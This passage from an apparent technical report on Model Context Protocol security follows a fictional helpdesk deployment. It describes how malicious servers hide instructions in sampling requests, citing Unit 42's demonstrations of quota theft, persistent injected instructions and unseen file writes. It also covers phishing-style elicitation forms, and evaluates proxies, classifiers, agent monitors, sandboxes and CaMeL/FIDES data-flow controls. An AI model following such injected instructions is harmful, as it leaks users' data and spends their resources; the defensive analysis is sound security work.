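*Sampling* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) and *Elicitation* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) require a client that supports either feature to declare that capability with every request, and a server must not ask for anything the client hasn't declared. Neither document requires the server to announce that it will ask. The definition of `read_ticket` could therefore be the same whether the tool never asks the employee anything or asks on every call.

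Servers may return an "input required" result only when a client calls a tool, reads a resource or fetches a prompt. They must not return one in reply to `tools/list`, so a scanner that only lists tools will never receive one from a server that follows the specification.

A scanner that calls the tools is more likely to see a malicious request, but it has to declare both capabilities first. An attacker benefits from obeying the rule against unsupported requests, because doing so hides the malicious request from simple scanners. The scanner must also answer the first request believably to see any later ones. If the company has the source code, reading it could also reveal such requests.

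It is easier to check the host. Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, a list that the community maintains, records which features each application supports:

| Host | Sampling | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code with GitHub Copilot | Yes | Yes |
| goose | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code | No | Yes |
| Codex | No | Yes |
| Cursor | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT | No | No |
| Claude Desktop | No | No |

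The list may be out of date for some products, but it shows that the risk depends heavily on the host. The same helpdesk server could use this feature to request information from an employee using Cursor, but not from one using Claude Desktop.

### Sampling

Sampling lets a server use a language model without having its own account with a model provider. The helpdesk server could use it to summarise a ticket with 60 replies. Its request contains the text for the model, a maximum output length and an optional system prompt. The client passes this to the model and returns the generated text and the model's name to the server.

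The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to read and edit the prompt before the model receives it, and to review the model's answer before the server receives it. Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP clients*, an introductory guide, confirms that human review is optional. A host could therefore follow the specification without showing the employee the prompt or the answer.

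A sampling request can also include tool definitions if the client has declared support for them. These definitions do not have to match any tool in the server's list. The model can call these tools, and the server then runs them and sends the results in another sampling request. A tool definition can therefore reach the model without appearing in `tools/list`, where a scanner could classify it and a client could compare it with a pinned hash.

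With another option, a server can ask the client to add context from all its connected servers. If the support assistant's client complied, the vendor's prompt could include material from the company's mail server, and the model's answer would go back to the vendor. The client may ignore this option, and the specification now discourages servers from using it.

#### Unit 42's demonstrations

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a malicious server could do with sampling. The researchers used a popular coding assistant but did not name it, because other products might have the same weaknesses. They adapted one of Anthropic's demonstration servers to offer a tool that summarised code. The tool did produce summaries, but its requests to the model also contained hidden instructions. The researchers demonstrated three effects:

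- **Use of the victim's model quota.** The model wrote a story of about 1,000 words along with the summary. The user paid for both but saw only the summary.
- **Lasting instructions.** The model's answer included an instruction that became part of the conversation. When the user asked a follow-up question, the assistant replied in the style of a pirate, as the instruction demanded.
- **Tool use that the user did not see.** The model called a file-writing tool and saved a file on the user's machine. Its answer mentioned this, but in the middle of the summary, where the user would probably miss it.

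In the first demonstration, the assistant removed the story when it condensed the tool's output for display, so the user could have found it only by opening the server's raw log. Unit 42 acknowledges that a host showing the model's full answer might have exposed the trick.

The other two effects suggest that more checks were missing. The assistant did not stop an instruction in the model's answer from entering the conversation, and it let the model write a file without the user's explicit consent. Unit 42 recommends separating the user's content from anything the server adds, removing instructions from the model's answers, and asking the user to approve every tool call.

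A metadata scan of this server would probably have found little, because the summary tool looked ordinary and the hidden instructions were in the sampling requests. The malicious server also supplied the file-writing tool, so a scan could have listed that ability but not revealed the plan to use it.

These demonstrations covered one product, reported no success rates, and came from a company that sells protection for AI systems. Sampling may not have been essential to all of them, since an ordinary tool result can also carry instructions. Unlike a tool result, though, sampling lets the server use a model directly at someone else's expense and receive the answer. If the helpdesk server requested 1,000 extra words every time an employee opened a ticket, and employees opened 200 tickets a day, the company would pay for 200,000 unwanted words a day. The client must respect the maximum length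 in each request, but the server chooses that maximum.

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, report that attacks through sampling worked between 58% and 72% of the time on three models from 2024. They also found that Claude Desktop, Cursor and the coding assistant Continue did not mark messages from sampling as coming from a server. Both findings need caution because the paper describes sampling as a capability that servers declare, which contradicts the current specification. The community list also does not show any of the three hosts as supporting sampling, so they may have had no sampling messages to mark.

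### Elicitation

Elicitation has two modes. The server can ask the client to show a form, or it can send the user to a web address.

#### Forms

A form request contains a message for the user and a schema for the fields, as in the example with two tickets. Fields can hold text, numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a list. The client must show which server is asking, let the user edit the answers before sending them and offer clear ways to decline or cancel. If the user accepts, the client repeats the call with the answers attached.

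A server must not use a form to ask for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials, but it may ask for names and email addresses. The server is responsible for following this rule, so a malicious one can break it. The client should check that an answer fits the schema, but a password entered in an ordinary text field would pass that check.

The server can also suggest default answers, and clients that support defaults should pre-fill the form with them. An employee in a hurry could then accept the form without typing anything.

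#### Web addresses

A server that needs a password or a payment has to send the user to a web page instead. The client must show the full address and get the user's consent before opening the page, and should highlight the domain. It must open the page in a way that prevents the client and the model from reading what the user types.

This is useful when the server is honest. If the helpdesk vendor needed access to the company's calendar, an employee could log in on the calendar provider's own page, and the password would never enter the model's context. The client would learn only that the employee had agreed to open the page.

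The same privacy helps a dishonest vendor. If the address leads to a fake login page, the client cannot see the employee enter a password there, so its last chance to prevent the theft is when it shows the address.

#### Why a deceptive request resembles phishing

In ordinary phishing, an attacker sends a message that seems to come from a trusted organisation and asks the victim to log in or supply information. A deceptive elicitation request works much the same way, but it appears inside an application the employee already trusts, just after they have asked that application to do something. A message that the helpdesk login has expired would seem natural after a request to open a ticket. The client must name the server that sent the request, but the employee still can't tell from this whether the reason given for the request is true.

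The specification's section on phishing covers a different attack, in which the server is honest. Suppose an attacker also has an account with the helpdesk vendor and asks the vendor's server to connect an outside service. The server produces a link, which the attacker sends to an employee of the support company. The employee opens it and approves the connection, thinking it is for their own account. The server then attaches the employee's access to the attacker's account. To prevent this, the server must check that the person who opens the link is the one who started the request, but a tool list does not show whether it makes this check.

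A host that refuses elicitation would block deceptive forms, but not every deceptive request. A malicious server can put a false login link in an ordinary tool result and rely on the model to pass it on to the user. Every model in Zhao and colleagues' test passed on harmful content. Such a request may be more convincing than a form, because it comes in the assistant's own words and without the server's name.

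### How people respond

No published test seems to have measured how applications display elicitation requests or how often people answer deceptive ones. The closest evidence is about the dialogs hosts use to request permission to call a tool.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) proposes a new way of asking for such permission and describes a study of 16 people who used AI agents. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully. The other 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. The researchers recruited this small group through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, so it may not be typical.

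Users who try to read a tool call may still miss part of it because of how the host displays it. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven hosts against tool poisoning. Claude Desktop and the coding agent Cline showed every parameter of a tool call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values in full. An attacker could hide stolen data in the part beyond the edge of the dialog.

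It is unclear how far these results apply to elicitation. Typing a password takes more thought than clicking a button, so people may be more careful with a form than with a permission prompt. But a form with every answer already filled in also needs only a click. An experiment could settle this by showing employees honest and deceptive requests during ordinary work and counting how many of each they accept.

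### What changed in 2026

#### Requests only during a call

A server may now ask for something only while it is handling a client's request. Earlier versions of the protocol recommended this but did not require it. The helpdesk server can no longer ask an employee to log in again while the assistant is idle, and a client that receives such a request should return an error. The employee is also more likely to understand why the question appeared.

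The rule does little to stop an attacker, who can wait for the next `read_ticket` call. The employee may not know about that call either, since the user's agent may have started it, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement. Almost no honest developers had to change anything. *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the proposal for the rule, reports that a search of GitHub found only one project that broke it, a contrived example by the proposal's author.

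#### The "input required" result

*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains that before July, a server that needed something during a call sent its own request while the call stayed open. The new revision removes these separate requests. To ask a question, the helpdesk server must now end the call with an "input required" result, and the client decides whether to call again. A program that inspects results can therefore also inspect the questions.

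The change barely alters the content of the requests. A deceptive form can carry the same message and fields as before, and the Python library delivers it to the same part of the host's code. Requests may even become more common. Model Context Protocol gives low adoption among remote servers as one reason for the change, because the old method needed long-lived connections that many of them could not support.

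*MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes an optional extension that lets a server run a long job in the background, pause it and wait for input. If the helpdesk vendor used it to export old tickets, the server could ask the employee a question long after the original request.

#### The deprecation of sampling

The July revision also deprecated sampling, so developers should not add it to new products and should plan to stop using it. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) cites low adoption and the difficulty of building sampling properly, with human approval and security checks, as the main reasons. Van Gent also calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features and expects its removal to reduce prompt injection and data theft.

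Deprecating sampling does not yet restrict attackers. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives the earliest possible removal as the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, and the maintainers may keep sampling longer. If the support assistant's host accepts sampling, the helpdesk server can still use the company's model.

Even if sampling were removed, a client and server that both use an older version of the protocol would still have it. Old versions may persist for some time, because the official TypeScript library still opens connections the 2025 way by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

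Servers that need a model should connect directly to a model provider instead. The helpdesk vendor would then pay for its own summaries and could no longer use the support company's quota. But the company would also lose the chance to review the prompts. Its customers' tickets might go to a model provider it had never heard of, and the vendor would not have to disclose that in the tool list either.

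## What can a runtime proxy catch?

A runtime proxy is a program between client and server that inspects, logs or blocks messages as they pass. It works while the agent is running, so it can inspect content that arrives after any metadata scan has finished, such as a hostile ticket or a form that asks for a password. A company can run one on each employee's machine, or a shared one, often called a gateway, for all its agents.

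A proxy receives the same tool definitions and results as the agent, so a server can't send the proxy a clean definition and the agent a poisoned one, as it could with a separate scanner. The server can still send a poisoned definition to just one customer.

### One ticket through a proxy

Suppose the support company puts a proxy between the assistant and both of its servers, and an employee asks for a reply to ticket 4812. A thorough proxy would do the following:

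1. The client requests each server's tool list. The proxy compares every definition with the approved one (pinning) and withholds any tool whose definition has changed.
2. The client calls `read_ticket`. The proxy checks the arguments before the vendor receives them. A ticket number should be short, so a login key in that field would be easy to spot.
3. The server may ask for something before it returns the ticket. The proxy can reject all sampling requests, and any form from a server that has no reason to question the employee.
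4. The server returns the ticket. The proxy inspects the text before the model receives it, and can pass it on, mask part of it or hold it back.
5. The model calls `lookup_customer` and then `send_email`. The proxy checks the customer and the recipient, and can stop either call.
6. The proxy logs every message with the time, the tool and the user.

Existing products cover different parts of this list. The gateway described in LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails* can check a call before it reaches the server and the result before it reaches the model. The proxy described in Wazuh's *Agentic / MCP proxy* can remove secrets from arguments on their way to an outside server.

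The security company Trail of Bits, in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), describes mcp-context-protector, a wrapper around a single server. It blocks the server until the user approves the server's instructions and tool definitions. If a tool's definition later changes, the wrapper withholds that tool, and if the server's instructions change, it blocks the whole server again. It can also send results to a text classifier and quarantine suspicious ones until the user reviews them.

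A proxy can stop an attack from a ticket that contains a malicious instruction at two points. It can recognise the instruction when the ticket arrives, which requires judging text, or it can block the harmful call that follows, which may need only a fixed rule.

### Fixed rules

MCP-Scan's proxy mode supports both kinds of check. According to Invariant Labs' *Proxying with mcp-scan proxy*, the command temporarily rewrites the configuration files on a machine so that MCP traffic goes through Invariant's gateway. It then prints each call and result and applies the user's rules. The protection lasts only while the command runs, and some clients need a restart before their traffic goes through the gateway.

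The default rules in Invariant Labs' *Guardrails in mcp-scan* check for links, secrets, personal information and content such as hate speech. They log what they find but don't block it. None checks for prompt injection, so the user has to add a rule for that. The guide gives two example rules for an email server. One blocks `send_email` unless the recipient has a company address. The other runs a classifier on the inbox and logs an alert if the agent sends an email after reading a suspicious message.

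The recipient rule gives the same answer however persuasive the hostile text is, and whichever model reads it. The support assistant would need a different version, because it has to write to customers outside the company. Two rules might work:

```
block send_email       unless the recipient wrote the open ticket
block lookup_customer  unless the customer wrote the open ticket
```

The company needs both the recipient rule and the lookup rule. The recipient rule alone would let the assistant send another customer's record to a stranger who submits a hostile ticket, because the stranger is the ticket's author. The lookup rule stops the assistant from fetching that record.

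Fixed rules have limits too. If the proxy took the author's address from a customer database that an attacker had altered, it would approve an email to the attacker. The lookup rule would also hinder an employee with a good reason to compare two customers' accounts. Someone also has to write rules for each tool. A wrapper around the mail server alone could not enforce the recipient rule, because the ticket comes from another server.

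Snyk's renamed version of MCP-Scan may no longer offer proxy mode. Its instructions describe on-demand and scheduled background scans, but no proxy. Snyk offers runtime checks in another product, Evo Agent Guard, which inspects tool calls and their results.

### Classifiers

MCP Defender is a desktop app for hosts such as Cursor and VS Code. According to Ecosyste.ms' *MCP Defender*, a catalogue page that reproduces the app's README, the app routes all tool calls and responses through itself and checks them against signatures. When the app launched, a language model did the checking. If the app finds something harmful, it asks the user whether to allow or block the call. The user may click through without reading, as most people in the small study of permission prompts did.

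MCP-Guard, a research system from Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Guard*, decides in three stages:

1. Pattern rules look for obvious signs of an attack, such as shell commands or the paths of private files. A high-risk match blocks the text immediately.
2. A neural classifier, trained on examples of attacks, estimates the probability that the remaining text is malicious.
3. A language model judges the text safe, unsafe or uncertain. If it is uncertain, the system uses the probability from the neural classifier and blocks the text if that exceeds a threshold, such as 0.45.

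Xing and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to the following counts on a test set of 432 attacks and 621 harmless texts:

| System | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules only | 168 | 4 | 2 ms |
| Pattern rules and neural classifier | 406 | 17 | 49 ms |
| All three stages, with GPT-4o-mini | 430 | 40 | 506 ms |
| MCP-Scan, for comparison | 370 | 1 | 613 ms |

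Adding the language model caught 24 more attacks but flagged another 23 harmless texts, and each check took about ten times as long. Whether that is an improvement depends on how common attacks are.

The test doesn't show how well MCP-Guard would work on tickets, because the harmless texts were all tool descriptions, the researchers had placed the attacks in the fields of tool definitions, and the language model is prompted to judge a tool description. The neural classifier had also been trained on examples from the same collection. Such figures also depend heavily on the test set. MCP-Scan caught 86% of the attacks in this test, but only 4 of the 120 malicious servers in Zhao and colleagues' test, most of which had no hostile text in their definitions.

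### An outside test on tool results

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen small third-party classifiers on the kind of text a proxy has to judge. Two of the test sets came from agent benchmarks. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and Slack. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, which is close to the support assistant's work.

Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without any attack, so every result was harmless. Liu then planted published attacks in the data and replayed the calls, counting a result as injected if it differed from the clean one. A third test set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and coding answers with attacks inserted. These are the results for five of the classifiers:

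| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks interrupted | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
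| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The false-alarm columns use each classifier's default setting. For the attack columns, Liu adjusted each classifier to flag 1% of the harmless texts in that test.

Some of the false alarms were obvious mistakes. PIGuard, for example, classified a message confirming a password update as an attack with full confidence. Because a single false alarm is enough to interrupt a task, the risk of interruption grows with each result checked. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of harmless results, which would have interrupted 69% of tasks.

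A high score on one test did not reliably predict a high score on another. PIGuard came first on BIPIA and near the bottom on AgentDojo. Its training data included more than a thousand BIPIA inputs, but none of the attack texts in Liu's main test. Horizon-Labs's training data included documents and tool results with planted instructions. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no attack text from any of the three tests in the training sources checked. Classifiers seem to work best on text in the same form as their training data.

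False-alarm rates were much more consistent between the two agent benchmarks. The support company could therefore learn a lot by running a classifier on a week of ordinary tickets before letting it block anything. It should also check the classifier's settings, such as how its input is labelled. The classifier Sheltron flagged 86% of harmless τ-bench results when Liu labelled them as "other" text, but only 4% when they were correctly labelled as tool results.

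The results on τ-bench are encouraging, but Liu planted the attacks only in product names and took them all from one published collection. Customer tickets are longer and much more varied than product names. Classifiers also do worse against attackers who adapt to them, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found for defences against prompt injection. Liu therefore treats the detection rates as upper limits.

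### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a large company's agents receive 100,000 tool results a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its proxy catches 95% of malicious results and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones:

```
real alerts   = 10 × 0.95       =   9.5
false alerts  = 99,990 × 0.005  = 500
share real    = 9.5 / 509.5     =   1.9%
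```

The proxy raises about 510 alerts a day, and fewer than 2% of them are real. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 17 hours. Catching every attack would barely help, because 10 alerts out of 510 would then be real. A lower false-alarm rate makes far more difference:

| Harmless results flagged | Alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,009 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 509 | 1.9% |
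| 0.05% | 59 | 16% |
| 0.005% | 14 | 66% |

Published tests can hide this problem because attacks make up so much of their test sets. Attacks made up 41% of MCP-Guard's test set, and 91% of the full system's alerts were correct. At the same error rates, it would raise about 6,450 alerts on the company's 100,000 daily results, and only about one in 650 would be real.

The problem is common in this field. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of attack in records of agents' actions. Attacks and other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in test sets that also included normal behaviour, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

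Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. On recorded AgentDojo sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, about a third of its alerts would be real. With Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, it flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions, and fewer than one alert in ten would be real at the same 2% rate. The share of real alerts would be much lower for both models at the attack rate in the example above.

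Some classifiers may have a false-alarm rate below 0.5%. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless results in Liu's two agent benchmarks. But even if those results were independent, a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 0.16% would flag none of them about one time in 20, and a 0.16% rate would still give the company 160 false alerts a day. At the looser setting that allows 1% false alarms, the smaller version caught about 61% of attacks on each benchmark.

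A company can also combine a classifier with a fixed rule. In Invariant Labs' second example, a suspicious message triggers an alert only if the agent then sends an email. If one in ten harmless results were followed by an email, this rule would cut the 500 false alerts to 50. About 16% of alerts would then be real, if every attack relied on email. The rule would do little for the support assistant, which sends an email after almost every ticket.

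A small company would have fewer false alerts to review. If the assistant handles 200 tickets a day with three results each, a false alert rate of 0.5% means three false alerts a day. But at the same attack rate as before, a malicious result would arrive only about once every 17 days. By then the reviewer would have dismissed about 50 false alerts and might well dismiss the real one.

The proxy could instead block everything it flags without asking anyone. For the large company, this would withhold about 500 harmless results a day from its agents. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, identifies false alarms as a primary operating burden of such filters.

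### Inspection at every request

Before July, a client and server began with a handshake, so a gateway could check both then and treat the rest of the connection as approved. The new revision removed sessions, and each request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and capabilities. Two requests in a row may reach different copies of the server, so a gateway can't rely on its approval of one when judging the next. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, therefore argues that gateways must inspect every call.

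The revision also makes some rules harder to enforce. To compare an email's recipient with the author of the open ticket, a proxy has to link both messages to the same task. The link may be obvious on one employee's machine. But a gateway that serves 50 employees can no longer group messages by session ID, so it needs something else, such as the employee's account and a task number that the host supplies. Otherwise, it might compare one employee's email with another's ticket.

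### Harm outside the proxy's reach

A proxy inspects MCP messages, but a server can do harm without sending any. The mail server is a program on the company's machine, and it can open files or connect to the internet directly. The malicious version of postmark-mcp added its blind copy after receiving the call, so the call would have passed even a strict rule about recipients. Stopping that kind of theft requires limits on the program itself, such as a sandbox.

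A host's built-in tools may also bypass the proxy. When a coding agent reads a file with its own file reader, it sends no MCP message. In Invariant Labs' first attack on Cursor, a proxy might have missed the model reading the private login key, but it could still have caught the key in an argument to the addition tool.

A proxy can't control what a remote server does with data it has received. It can remove a credit card number from an argument before the helpdesk vendor receives it, but it can't detect whether the vendor copies, sells or loses the rest. The vendor already holds the customers' tickets and could misuse them without any unusual message passing through the proxy.

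Trail of Bits notes that its wrapper also has no access to the full conversation. The wrapper therefore can't check whether a call to `lookup_customer` fits what the employee asked for, or use a monitor such as AlignmentCheck, which needs the employee's request. Because the host has the conversation, the tool definitions and the model's intended call, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, in their classification of MCP defences, consider it a uniquely effective place to check actions before they happen.

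#### False answers

A result can also be false without looking suspicious. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) studies servers that answer honestly at first and later falsify or withhold information. It argues that existing runtime monitors have nothing to flag if a false answer has the right format and breaks no rule.

SHIELD is a proxy that uses a server's early answers to establish what is normal, then checks later ones for missing fields, unusual numbers and other deviations. A language model can also judge whether an answer is plausible. Its developers tested SHIELD on 360 tasks with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's final answer adopted the server's false information.

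| Type of attack | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| All nine types | 69.5% | 42.7% |
| Meaning reversed, such as "in stock" to "out of stock" | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Numbers or sentiment altered gradually | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Genuine data about the wrong person or thing | 90.6% | 74.0% |

Of these, SHIELD did worst on genuine data about the wrong subject, because such data is internally consistent. If `lookup_customer` returned a different customer's real record, nothing in the format or figures would reveal the mistake. A fixed rule that compared the customer number in the call with the one in the record might catch it, unless the server had also changed the number in the record.

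The models were much better at refusing planted instructions to reveal secrets than at questioning false data. This suggests that as models get better at resisting injections, false data will make up more of the remaining risk, and a classifier that looks for instructions will not detect it.

SHIELD also flagged an average of 7.7% of honest responses. It needs a period of honest behaviour to learn from, so if a server gives deceptive responses from the first call, SHIELD could learn the wrong baseline. SHIELD's developers produced these results, on tasks in which the agents mostly looked things up and took no irreversible actions.

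### The proxy's own costs

A proxy has to read every ticket, customer record and email that passes through it. An attacker who took over a shared gateway could read all of that traffic and might be able to alter it. The proxy's log also contains private data that someone has to protect and eventually delete. Some checks may share data with third parties. For example, MCP-Scan's moderation rule needs an OpenAI key, so it presumably sends text to OpenAI.

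A gateway can also break down, so its owner has to decide in advance what happens to messages when it does. If messages pass unchecked, the agents lose their protection without anyone noticing, but if all messages stop, the agents can't use their tools. The support company could let `read_ticket` continue and block `send_email` until the gateway is working again. Employees could still read tickets, and a hostile ticket couldn't make an agent send data out by email.

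Delay is a smaller problem. If MCP-Guard's times held for the support assistant, checking three results with all three stages would add about 1.5 seconds to a task, or about 0.15 seconds without the language model. Reviewing changed definitions takes more of people's time, and Trail of Bits recommends that security engineers do it centrally if a server changes often.

The log can justify some of these drawbacks even when the proxy detects nothing. If the support company had used postmark-mcp through a proxy, the proxy would not have raised an alert. But once Koi published its discovery, the company could have listed every email sent since the malicious update from the log and told the affected customers.

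## What do isolation and data-flow rules add?

Isolation and data-flow rules restrict what an agent and its servers can do whether or not anyone notices something wrong, while scanners and classifiers have to recognise an attack to stop it. Microsoft's rule of thumb for developers is that anything an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do because of a prompt injection or the model's own mistake. The support company should therefore ask how much damage the worst possible ticket could do if the model obeyed it.

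*Bounded Agents* (2026), which proposes limits on what agents may do, bases its test on this assumption. It cites a Gray Swan competition in which attackers fooled all 13 frontier models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The test therefore inserts the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, without requiring an injection to work, so the result depends on the controls and not on how easily the model is fooled.

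### Isolating the server process

A local MCP server usually has broad access to the machine it runs on. The support company's mail server needs only one credential and a connection to one email provider, but it may also be able to read the employee's documents and login keys. A sandbox removes access a program doesn't need. One common kind is a container, which gives the program its own restricted view of files and the network. Another is WebAssembly, a portable format whose programs can reach only the resources the surrounding system grants them.

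| Resource | Allow the mail server | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Its own program files | The employee's documents and login keys |
| Network | The email provider's address | Every other address |
| Credentials | A key that can only send email | Keys for the helpdesk and other services |

Tan and colleagues built such a restricted mode into SandScope, their audit program. In its WebAssembly mode, a server receives only selected environment variables and one data folder, and SandScope denies or controls its network access by default. This also produces evidence that a metadata scan lacks. The monitor recorded one real server's blocked attempts to contact an outside host, although nothing in its tool metadata suggested network use. Four of the 33 servers compared showed network activity that their metadata had not suggested.

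Few existing servers can run in WebAssembly without extra work. Half of the 30 programs in Tan and colleagues' controlled test ran outside it, and so did most of the real servers. SandScope can run an ordinary server unmodified, but that mode doesn't isolate the server, so Tan and colleagues recommend adding a container such as Docker or the Linux sandbox Bubblewrap.

Of the 91 repositories that SandScope tried to run, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start or complete the handshake, and six failed during tool calls. Missing dependencies, missing credentials and unclear start commands can cause such failures, so the figures show how hard it is to run unfamiliar servers automatically rather than how many servers a container could isolate.

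A more lasting problem is that many tools need broad access to be useful. Of the 1,127 tools that Tan and colleagues catalogued, 500 had network access among their declared abilities, 348 could control a browser and 62 could run commands or other programs. A browser tool has to visit whatever sites its users need, so it can't be limited to a single permitted address as the mail server can.

The company also can't sandbox the vendor's helpdesk server, because it runs on the vendor's machines, so the company can only limit the data and credentials it gives the vendor.

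### Attacks that use permitted access

A sandbox does not stop an attacker from misusing a permitted tool with permitted credentials. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. If a hostile ticket causes the assistant to email another customer's record to a stranger, all three tools work as intended. The sandbox has to let the mail server contact the email provider, and the stolen record leaves through that connection.

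A sandbox that only allows connections to a list of permitted network addresses would also have missed the malicious version of postmark-mcp, because the blind copy was part of an ordinary email and went through the same email service. The sandbox would have had to inspect the outgoing message to find the extra recipient. It could still have stopped the package from reading the employee's files if the attacker had tried that too.

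Narrower credentials can prevent some misuse. In Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, a credential limited to the public Pacman repository would have prevented the leak whatever the model did. The support assistant would ideally use a credential that opens only the record of the customer who wrote the current ticket, if the vendor offers one.

The host also needs limits. A sandbox around the malicious server in Invariant Labs' first attack would not have protected the private files, because Cursor itself read them.

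### How CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates the choice of actions from the handling of untrusted text. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two language models, only one of which may direct tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its design, which works like this:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, before anyone has fetched the ticket.
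2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables, which the planning model doesn't read.
3. When the program needs something from free text, it passes the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The answer becomes another variable.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their restrictions.
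5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, its arguments and their origins against a policy, and then allows or blocks the call.

Suppose that `read_ticket` returns the sender's address in a separate field, which the vendor fills in from the customer's login. The program for answering ticket 4812 might be:

```python
ticket = read_ticket("4812")
record = lookup_customer(ticket.sender)
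reply  = quarantined_model("Draft a reply", ticket.text, record)
send_email(to=ticket.sender, body=reply)
```

The company's policy would say where each argument may come from:

| Argument | Permitted origin |
|---|---|
| Customer in `lookup_customer` | The employee's request or the verified sender field |
| Recipient in `send_email` | The employee's request or the verified sender field |
| Body of `send_email` | Anything the recipient may read, including the ticket's text |

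If the ticket contains an instruction to look up another customer, the planning model never receives it, so the program contains no such lookup. The quarantined model does receive the instruction and may try to follow it. But it has no tools, so it can only spoil the draft, which then goes to the person who wrote the ticket.

Even when the plan is fixed in advance, an attacker can still change the data it uses. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the reply to "the address given in the ticket". The program would then use the quarantined model to extract an address from the ticket, and the attacker's text would supply one. The program would make the calls the employee wanted, but with the attacker's recipient. CaMeL blocks the email because it has recorded that the address came from the ticket's text, which the policy doesn't allow as a source of recipients.

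### How FIDES labels data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System). Information-flow control restricts where data may go based on its origin or sensitivity, using rules enforced outside the model. CaMeL also enforces such rules, but FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time.

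FIDES gives each piece of data a label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and another for confidentiality, which can be a list of permitted readers. Combined data is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. If a draft somehow mixed customer A's ticket with customer B's record, its readers would be:

```
A's ticket   {employees, A}
B's record   {employees, B}
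draft        {employees, A} ∩ {employees, B} = {employees}
```

Customer A is not on the resulting list, so FIDES would refuse to email the draft to A.

In a simple system of this kind, a single ticket would make the whole conversation untrusted, and the policy would block every important action. FIDES avoids this by putting the untrusted text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can see the trusted sender field and choose it as the recipient. It can pass the hidden ticket to a quarantined model, which drafts a reply, and use that draft as the body of the email while it stays hidden. Costa and colleagues give the same rule for a messaging tool, where the recipient must come from a trusted context but the message may contain untrusted text.

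Some tasks depend on what the untrusted text contains. An employee might ask the assistant to look up the sender's record only if the ticket is about a bill. Under a strict policy, FIDES would refuse the lookup, because the ticket's text would determine whether it happens. A company could make an exception for a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model. An attacker could then trigger an unnecessary lookup of the sender's own record, but the answer carries only one bit of information, which is not enough to name another customer. A choice among eight options would give the attacker three bits, and free text would give far more.

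A CaMeL program can contain `if` statements, and untrusted text can affect which branch runs but cannot add a new one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and don't count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee. A company that never wants a ticket to trigger a lookup therefore also has to forbid branches that depend on untrusted text.

### Security and completed tasks

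Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo's 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, using GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, and the number of successful injections in a separate test with attacks:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
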